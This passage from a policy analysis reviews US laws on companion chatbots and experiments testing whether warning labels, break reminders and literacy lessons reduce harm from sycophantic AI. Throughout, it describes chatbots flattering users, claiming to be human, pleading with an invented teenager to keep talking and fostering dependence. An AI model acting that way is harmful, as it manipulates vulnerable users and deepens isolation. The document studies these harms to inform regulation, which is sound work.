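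Most of these duties are warnings. The main exception is California's rule on suicide and self-harm, which protects adults too. A company may not let its companion chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing such content. It could prevent the content by retraining the model or blocking replies. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal statements, but the only response it specifies is a referral, which could leave it to the user to contact the service.

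SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law firm ZwillGen thinks this means simple keyword filtering will not be enough. If courts agree, companies will need better guards, since a keyword filter could easily miss indirect wording like the simulated widow's.

The rule on sexual content requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Written sexual role-play appears to fall outside the rule unless it directly tells a minor to do so.

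California's annual reports will include how many crisis referrals each company made, but not how many crises it missed. A company whose detector misses half of all crises would report fewer referrals than one whose detector catches them all, and readers could mistake the worse product for the safer one. *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) makes a similar objection to Washington's law, which doesn't require companies to publish failure rates.

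Suppose that Mia, the invented fifteen-year-old, lived in California and had given the app her real age. She began talking to Ash at 10 p.m., so the first required break reminder would appear at 1 a.m., a few minutes before she wrote that she didn't see the point of being here any more. The crisis rule would apply to that message. But SB 243 would not have stopped Ash from telling her earlier that only Ash had ever understood her, or that it would feel lonely without her.

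The two laws also cover different products. California's applies to systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several conversations, which may well include ChatGPT. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), a system counts only if its makers designed it to simulate a relationship in all three of these ways: remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general chatbot could argue that its product is exempt, even if many users confide in it.

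According to the California Legislature's own analysis, late amendments to SB 243 removed the three-hourly reminders for adults, replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and exempted smart speakers and some video games. JCOTS reports that industry representatives had asked for substantial changes, and that many of the bill's supporters then withdrew their endorsement. Losing the audits probably mattered more than losing the reminders, because an auditor might have discovered a filter that didn't work.

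### What the twelve laws have in common

Several states modelled their bills on SB 243, so the same duties recur. The counts below come from Tobey and colleagues and describe the laws as of 1 September 2026.

| Duty | Laws | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI system | 12 | Warning |
| Detect suicidal statements and refer users to help | 12 | Warning, unless the company also blocks or changes replies |
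| Give minors extra protection | 10 (all but New York and Rhode Island) | Varies |
| Escalate repeated or severe crises | 3 (Colorado, Georgia, Oregon) | Guard or administrative control |
| Estimate users' ages | 2 (Colorado, Georgia) | Guard |
| Stop chatbots from claiming to any user that they are human | 1 (Washington) | Guard or substitution |
| Keep from minors any companion capable of specified harms | 1 (Connecticut) | Elimination, for minors |

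The ten laws with extra protection for minors generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulative ways of prolonging use, and emotional dependence, along with controls for parents. Washington's, for example, prohibits a chatbot from prompting a child to return for companionship or encouraging secrecy from trusted adults. Such a duty is difficult to meet with a filter alone, because these behaviours are spread through ordinary conversation, so it pushes companies towards substitution. At most nine of the twelve laws impose such a duty, since SB 243 has no such clause, and they impose it only for minors.

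Oregon's law requires companies to intervene further if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number, and to use clinical expertise to decide how. This addresses chatbots that carry on as before after an interruption, as a Character.AI character did in the simulated crises. Washington's rule would also be relevant to Character.AI's Oscar Wilde character, which assured a user that it was "quite human".

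Connecticut's law comes closest to elimination. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company may not offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A strict reading could rule out every current companion for minors, because a language model is capable of almost any reply. Even the safest chatbots in MIRROR-Eval sometimes behaved harmfully, although its list of behaviours differs from Connecticut's. Courts may read the clause more leniently, and companies could then comply by improving the model. Californian legislators passed a similar conditional ban, AB 1064, but the governor vetoed it, as the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) records.

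Illinois, which is not among the twelve, has eliminated one use of chatbots for people of all ages by prohibiting those designed to provide therapy. But people can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot, and the ban may lead some of them to use one with less clinical oversight than Therabot had in its trial.

### Stricter laws in California and New York

Both pioneering states passed second laws in the autumn of 2026. California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September, is named after Adam Raine. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The time limit is a guard if it closes the conversation, and the alert is an administrative control.

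SB 1119 also brings back independent audits. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that developers must assess a model's risks to children and show how they tried to eliminate them. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, required this before developers released any new or substantially modified chatbot from July 2027. Assessment before each such release suits products whose models change every few months.

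New York's governor signed a more radical law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. They include:

- claims to be human, to be alive or to have human emotions
- any suggestion of a personal relationship with the user
- flattery and sycophancy
- emotional appeals and personal opinions
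- encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from other people
- the use of personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before

These mostly require substitution, since the company has to change how the model talks. The limit on memory goes further and eliminates a function. In New York, Ash could no longer say it would be lonely, call itself Mia's friend or remember the past four months. Minors could still use a chatbot, but it would have few of a companion's features.

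The law also closes the gap in its predecessor's definition. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, and exempts an assistant only if it can't talk about anything outside its specified purpose. Companies must check that a user is an adult before offering the listed features, and can't rely on the user's word. Many adults in New York may therefore have to prove their age to use a general chatbot that remembers their personal lives.

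Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told Levy that several categories were broad or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a fifteen-year-old which of her two poems is better might be giving a personal opinion. The memory clause is a more serious problem because, read literally, it could stop a chatbot from taking into account that a teenager had mentioned suicide the day before, although danger often shows only across several conversations. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and an exception for crisis detection would be sensible.

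With this law, Rhode Island is the only one of the twelve states without special protections for minors. The states have moved up the hierarchy quickly, from requiring notices in 2025 to restricting how the model talks in 2026. No one knows yet whether the newer laws protect children better, since New York's isn't in force.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could use these controls to give teenagers the same protection in every state. The GUARD Act would apply elimination by barring minors from using AI companions and requiring companies to verify the age of every account holder. Neither chamber of Congress had passed the bill when JCOTS reviewed it in August 2026.

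The KIDS Act requires less and has advanced further, having passed the House of Representatives. Its chatbot rules would require disclosures, crisis resources for minors and a break reminder after three hours. A third bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require similar warnings and prevent states from legislating on the same matters. If Congress passed it in that form, the national minimum could also become the maximum, weakening stricter state laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots.

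Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz have proposed "family accounts" that would let parents control how their children use chatbots (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). These accounts would be an administrative control.

None of these bills had become law by 30 November 2026. On that date, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted that no federal law specifically required companies to test chatbots for harm to children. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

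### Telling users what they already know

All twelve laws require disclosure, the duty that Data & Society, an American research institute, criticises most directly. The institute spent more than a year interviewing people who use chatbots for emotional support, along with clinicians and developers. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that users generally knew they were not talking to a human and found comfort in the conversations anyway. A notice that they are talking to a chatbot can't do much for users who already know it.

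Sewell Setzer's case fits this account. Subramanian notes that Character.AI already displayed the line "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" when he used it. One death can't show that disclosures never help, and Data & Society's interviews don't measure how many users are confused. Young children and people who are losing touch with reality are most likely to be confused, so a disclosure may still matter to a minority. Experiments have tested whether such reminders change what users believe or do.

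Oduro also objects that the laws limit a chatbot's design mainly for minors. Most of these protections end when a user turns eighteen, though the institute's research found that chatbots can deepen dependence or detachment from reality at any age. JCOTS likewise found documented harm among both adults and minors. It reports that several states concentrated on minors because a presidential order discourages states from regulating AI but exempts "child safety protections".

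Data & Society wants to restrict manipulative design for all users and require "downshifts" that make a chatbot less engaging as a conversation goes on or a user becomes distressed. It would keep disclosures but have them appear during emotional exchanges and explain the risks and the signs of dependence.

Adults have a stronger claim than children to choose a flattering companion, so rules for them are harder to justify. As a compromise, JCOTS suggests that companies give everyone a default model with little sycophancy and no romantic or sexual conversation, and let adults create an account to unlock other versions. This would protect people who keep the default, but someone already dependent on a companion would probably unlock another version.

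### The case for modest rules

Disclosures and crisis protocols cost little. A small company can add a notice in an afternoon, whereas retraining and testing a model takes specialists and money. If the law required retraining and only the largest companies could afford it, users might have fewer products to choose from, and the remaining ones would not necessarily be the safest.

They are also easier to enforce. An investigator can open an app and see whether the notice appears. To prove that a reply was flattery, a state would need experts, who can disagree, as the clinicians who rated OpenAI's models did. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often short of staff. The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for breaches of the 2025 law, but the penalty won't deter companies if the office can't investigate. Vague terms may become clearer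 with time, and Colorado's attorney general has already proposed detailed rules.

Free speech is the most uncertain part of the argument. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, and JCOTS notes that it also protects a right to listen, which chatbot users might invoke. American courts are generally more tolerant of laws that require a company to state a plain fact about its product than of laws that restrict what it may say. A rule against "personal opinions" is therefore more likely to be struck down than a required notice that the chatbot is software.

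ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accepts that chatbots need effective rules for children's safety, but objects to age verification and "nebulous definitions" of harm. Targeted duties avoid some of these problems. For example, a crisis protocol that covers all users does not require age verification.

A bereaved parent named Montoya, who is suing a chatbot company, told CBS News that Colorado's law was so flawed that closing its loopholes would take several years. Jodeh, who supported the law, answered that it would at least protect children for the next year and that legislators could strengthen it later. That is a fair reason to begin with modest rules, provided legislators revisit them, as those in California and New York did within about a year.

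### Google and the state bills

Companies have tried to shape these laws, and their influence is clearest in the exemptions. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but added limits on companies' duties. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted who could sue, in some cases to the attorney general alone, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor.

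Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accuses lobbyists of supplying whole bills to legislators.

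The similar wording suggests coordination but doesn't prove who wrote it, since states often copy one another. Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho have since enacted laws, and legislators can change a bill substantially before passing it. The final laws in Colorado and Georgia are stricter about age than critics feared, because both require companies to make some effort to estimate users' ages.

An exemption in a law can matter more than a control's level in the hierarchy. If a law required the safest possible model but exempted chatbots inside social networks and search engines, many teenagers would get no protection from it.

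Industry support alone is a poor guide to a law's strength. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a federal law with disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and protocols that pause a conversation about self-harm and direct the user to help. Most of these measures are near the bottom of the hierarchy. But OpenAI supported SB 1119, which includes time limits and outside audits.

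### Warnings and safer designs in court

People injured by a product can also sue its maker, and under American product liability law, safer design takes priority over warnings. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out this priority in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under section 2, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The official commentary adds that if a maker can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than warn people and leave a significant risk in place.

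The institute's previous version, from 1965, was easier on manufacturers, who could assume that people would read and heed a warning. Neither version binds the courts, and states apply different tests, but many judges follow the institute's work.

To show that a safer design was "reasonable", a family suing over a chatbot would have to show that it was feasible and still did its job. The British trial of relationship-seeking models offers some support, because participants found the more distant versions just as helpful. A company could answer that a companion chatbot needs warmth to serve its purpose.

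The principle also applies only if a chatbot is a product. Courts have traditionally treated a machine as a product but not the ideas in a book, and a chatbot resembles both. In Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, the federal judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, though not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Her ruling let the case continue but didn't decide whether the design was defective, and the case later settled. Other courts may follow her reasoning but don't have to.

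The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the privacy group EPIC, treats chatbots as products and compares them to a charger that catches fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors and publish their test results.

Families can object to both a chatbot's design and its lack of a warning. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists these as separate claims. SB 243 rules out neither, since it states that its duties add to those under other laws. A company that showed Mia every notice California requires could still have to defend in court its decision to use a character that pleaded with her to stay.

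## Warnings, reminders and user training: what experiments found

All twelve state laws on companion chatbots rely on telling users something, if only that the chatbot is an AI system. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether such notices protect people. In their experiment, 2,610 adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Only the label above the chat differed between groups.

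### A label above a flattering chatbot

The researchers recruited participants online and kept those who had been in a dispute like one of four examples, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in another person's business. Each participant then had an eight-turn conversation with GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and not to suggest any step, such as an apology, unless the participant asked about one.

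One group saw no label. The other groups each saw one of three labels, displayed as a banner throughout the conversation. The basic label read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The impact label repeated the sycophancy label's text and added a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

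Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot. They also rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the groups using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary:

d = (average with label − average without label) ÷ standard deviation

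The biggest effect in this experiment was −0.18, on trust in the chatbot's moral character. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small. At −0.18, if one person who had seen the label and one who hadn't were picked at random, the one who had seen it would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The basic label, which is closest to what most of the laws require, had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and say they were less likely to use it again, with effects between −0.11 and −0.18. They did not make people feel less understood or cared for. No label reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The impact label was the most alarming, but it worked no better than the sycophancy label.

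### How firm the negative result is

An experiment can fail to find a benefit because there isn't one or because the experiment was too small to detect it. To tell these cases apart, Ibrahim and colleagues set a rule that they would conclude a label made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Positive numbers in the table are improvements, meaning that people were less sure they were right or more willing to make amends.

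| Label | Less sure of being right | More willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Of the six intervals, only the two for the basic and impact labels' effects on repairing the conflict clearly meet the rule. The basic label's interval for being right ends at 0.15 after rounding, so it could meet the rule or just miss it. The other three are compatible with a small benefit. Five of the six estimates are also in the hoped-for direction, although this is weak evidence because all six depend on the same unlabelled group. The experiment therefore shows that large benefits are unlikely, but not that the labels have no effect.

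A small benefit can be judged against the effect of changing the model, which in Cheng and colleagues' experiment moved people's ratings of being in the right by about one point out of seven. If these ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the most favourable value in the table, 0.20 standard deviations, is 0.3 of a point, less than a third of that effect. Changing the model moved willingness to repair the conflict by about half a point, and the sycophancy label could at best have recovered about half of that. The actual estimates are less than a fifth of either effect.

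That comparison is rough because it combines two experiments with different participants. Ibrahim and colleagues could have made the comparison directly by including a group that used a less sycophantic model, but all their participants used the same model. Also, because the disputes were ambiguous, some participants were presumably in the right, and a good label shouldn't have changed their minds.

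A single short conversation also can't show what a label does over months. People may stop noticing it, as Mia stopped noticing the line under her chats with Ash, or their distrust may grow with each reminder. The researchers did not recruit people in crisis or prone to delusion, who might respond differently.

The most encouraging result for labels is that people said they were less likely to return. If users did come back less often, they would be exposed to less flattery, even if each conversation influenced them as much as before. But the participants were only predicting their own behavior, and with a chatbot they had just met. A person who depends on a companion chatbot has much stronger reasons to return. A company could test this by showing the label to a random half of its users and comparing how often the two groups return.

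### Why knowing may not be enough

The stronger labels lowered trust, so at least some participants must have read and believed them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects people's deliberate judgement of the chatbot, whereas flattery may work by making them feel understood, and the labels did not change that feeling. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

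Users will also find it hard to act on a warning about sycophancy if they can't recognise it. Bo et al. (2025) studied 24 users, most of whom could not detect when a chatbot was being excessively sycophantic. Mia might believe a banner about flattery and still think Ash was right about her friend.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated users who always draw the most rational conclusion from what a chatbot says. Agreeable chatbots could still lead these users into confident false beliefs, and neither warning the users nor adding factual safeguards fully prevented this, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds*. A chatbot can mislead without stating anything false by mentioning only the facts that support a user's suspicion, and a user who knows this still has to guess what was left out. The simulation involved no real people,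 so it can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that paying closer attention would not fully protect users.

Awareness also offered little protection in other experiments. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The Decoder reports that knowing the reply came from an AI did not protect people from its influence. In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), Marvel and Ju tested warnings in political discussions, where sycophancy can make people overconfident in their opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the warnings did not reduce this effect.

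### Could a reminder make loneliness worse?

A useless label does little harm, but a reminder could harm an isolated person by upsetting them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo raised this concern in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They did not test reminders. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they start from the same premise as Data & Society's criticism of the laws, which is that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know their companions aren't human.

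Laestadius and Campos-Castillo then argue that a reminder could strengthen the attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because they believe that, unlike a person, it won't judge them or tell anyone at school or work. Doing so tends to make people feel closer to a companion, so reminding them why confiding feels safe might encourage the dependence that legislators want to prevent.

The researchers also expect reminders to cause sadness, because some users take comfort from a companion chatbot while grieving that it isn't real. Laestadius said that reminding an isolated person of this "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The researchers suggest that in extreme cases reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they point to the final message of one young person who died. A single case is reason to study the risk, but it can't show how common the risk is.

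*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a separate study of online posts by Character.AI users, supports parts of this argument. It classed about a fifth of the posts as showing emotional attachment. In one case, a chatbot's claim to be real made a user want it to be true, and the user was distressed to know that the chatbot was artificial. This case is also an argument for stopping characters from claiming to be real, as Washington's law does, since the disappointment began with the claim.

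Some evidence goes against the idea that people confide more in a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot when researchers introduced it as human. The experiment had only 22 participants and short conversations, so it is far too small to settle the question. Ibrahim and colleagues' basic label had no detectable effect on how people saw the chatbot, which is somewhat reassuring. But they didn't measure distress or loneliness, and their participants were discussing a quarrel with a chatbot that was new to them.

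Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, and think they may do less harm in conversations that are less emotionally intense. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo calls for research on how to word reminders and when to show them. Data & Society instead recommends disclosures that appear during emotional exchanges and explain the signs of dependence. Both proposals are reasonable, and a trial could compare them by showing the same reminder at different points in a conversation and measuring users' distress, disclosure and later use. A law that requires a reminder every three hours follows neither proposal, because the timing does not depend on what the user is talking about.

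### Break reminders

Break reminders could work even if labels don't, because people can close an app without changing their opinion of it. No known experiment has measured whether the reminders make chatbot users stop, although California already requires them for minors and ChatGPT shows them to teenagers.

The likely value of warnings and reminders depends on how many people obey them. Suppose a reminder appears after three hours to users who would otherwise stay another hour, and 20% of them leave. The average session would then be 12 minutes shorter. A timer that closed the app would cut the full hour, minus any time people then spent with another chatbot. On these invented figures, the timer would reduce total chatbot use more than the reminder unless users spent over 80% of that hour with another chatbot.

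A company could test this within weeks by randomly giving users no reminder, a reminder or an enforced pause. It would need to record how long users stayed and whether they came back the same night, and ask them which other chatbots they had used. A longer trial could show whether people learn to dismiss the reminder automatically, as Mia did at midnight.

### Warnings that the chatbot may be wrong

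Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. The review separates doubting an answer from checking it and from acting on it, because a warning can affect one without affecting the others. Across the studies reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

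In a randomised trial with medical students, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI as a source in advance made people trust it less in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims, a split like the one in the sycophancy experiment.

A disclaimer can also make people more cautious without helping them judge when to trust a model's advice. In another trial that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that left them to work out the answer. Each measure made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but in general they did not get better at deciding when to rely on the model.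 Some participants became more confident after making poor decisions.

More specific information looks more promising. In one study, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. People also relied less on wrong answers when the answers linked to sources, probably because links make checking easier.

Many harmful claims in companion chats are harder to check than factual errors. A user can look up the date of a battle, but to check Ash's claim that no one else has ever understood her, Mia would have to rely on her own memories of friends and family, at one in the morning after a quarrel. A warning about companions might therefore work better if it described a pattern she could recognise, such as a character criticising her friends whenever she mentions them. No one has tested such a warning on companion users.

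### Teaching people to use chatbots

A short lesson can have the same problem as a general disclaimer. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had Estonian students aged 18 and 19 spend about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. A control group read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

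| | Lesson | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct suggestions ignored | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in accepting wrong suggestions could easily be due to chance, but the students who had the lesson ignored significantly more of the correct ones. On average, they correctly decided whether to use ChatGPT's suggestion on about 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. But the experiment had only 36 students, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit.

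Longer teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop that improved how 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 used and judged a language model's answers in a science task. The contrast with a four-minute text supports Liberati and colleagues' objection that the hierarchy treats all training alike. But the two studies also differed in age group, task and measures, so the length of the teaching may not explain the whole difference.

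Physicians can still follow bad chatbot advice after long training in AI. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. All the physicians had taken the programme, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

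None of these lessons concerned emotional dependence or a crisis. Pupils checking a science answer are calm and have been told to look for mistakes, which a lonely teenager seeking comfort may not want to do. Workplace training had a similar gap, since workers who behaved more safely were not noticeably healthier. A test of chatbot lessons should therefore track pupils outside school and measure how much they use companion chatbots, how dependent they become and whether they ask other people for help.

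Some habits might help because they change what the chatbot does. *Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, showed in experiments that models are less sycophantic when users put a statement as a question. Mia could ask Ash whether everyone at school had really turned against her, instead of saying that they had. Because the habit reduces the hazard itself, she wouldn't have to resist a flattering reply after reading it. She would still have to remember to phrase it as a question, and no one has tested whether teaching people this habit protects them.

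### Cases in which warnings work

A short warning can reduce a chatbot's influence, at least when the chatbot is arguing with the user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can present information selectively and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

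The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), an average of about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly. In contrast, the labels on the sycophantic chatbot lowered trust but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence.

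The most likely explanation is that the chatbot usually argued against what participants already thought. A warning gives people a reason to resist when they have a view to defend, but people who are told they were right have no such motive, because they would have to argue against themselves. The experiments also differed in other ways, since Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives and manipulation, participants read it before the conversation, and the subject was politics rather than their own conduct. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing participants the same warning before they talk to a sycophantic chatbot.

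If the explanation is right, warnings may help with some companion hazards more than others. Mia had already decided to sleep when Ash said it would feel lonely, so a notice that characters may try to keep her talking could help her recognise the tactic and log off. The notice would probably help less when Ash agreed that everyone had turned against her, because she already believed it.

Fact-checkers' warning labels also work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) as evidence that these labels reduce both belief in false content and sharing of it. Each label marks a particular item that someone has examined, whereas a banner above a chat applies equally to every reply and leaves the user to work out which ones to doubt. Giving up a flattering account of one's own quarrel is also more painful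 than giving up a false story about a politician, because it can make people think less of themselves.

Software could make chatbot warnings more like fact-checkers' labels by marking particular replies, as Safety Nudges and SHIELD do. The warnings would then depend on how well the software recognised harm, and SHIELD missed about four in ten inappropriate replies in its own test. Users might also assume that an unmarked reply had been approved, so a trial would need to measure whether people became more trusting of the harmful replies the software missed, as well as more doubtful of those it caught.
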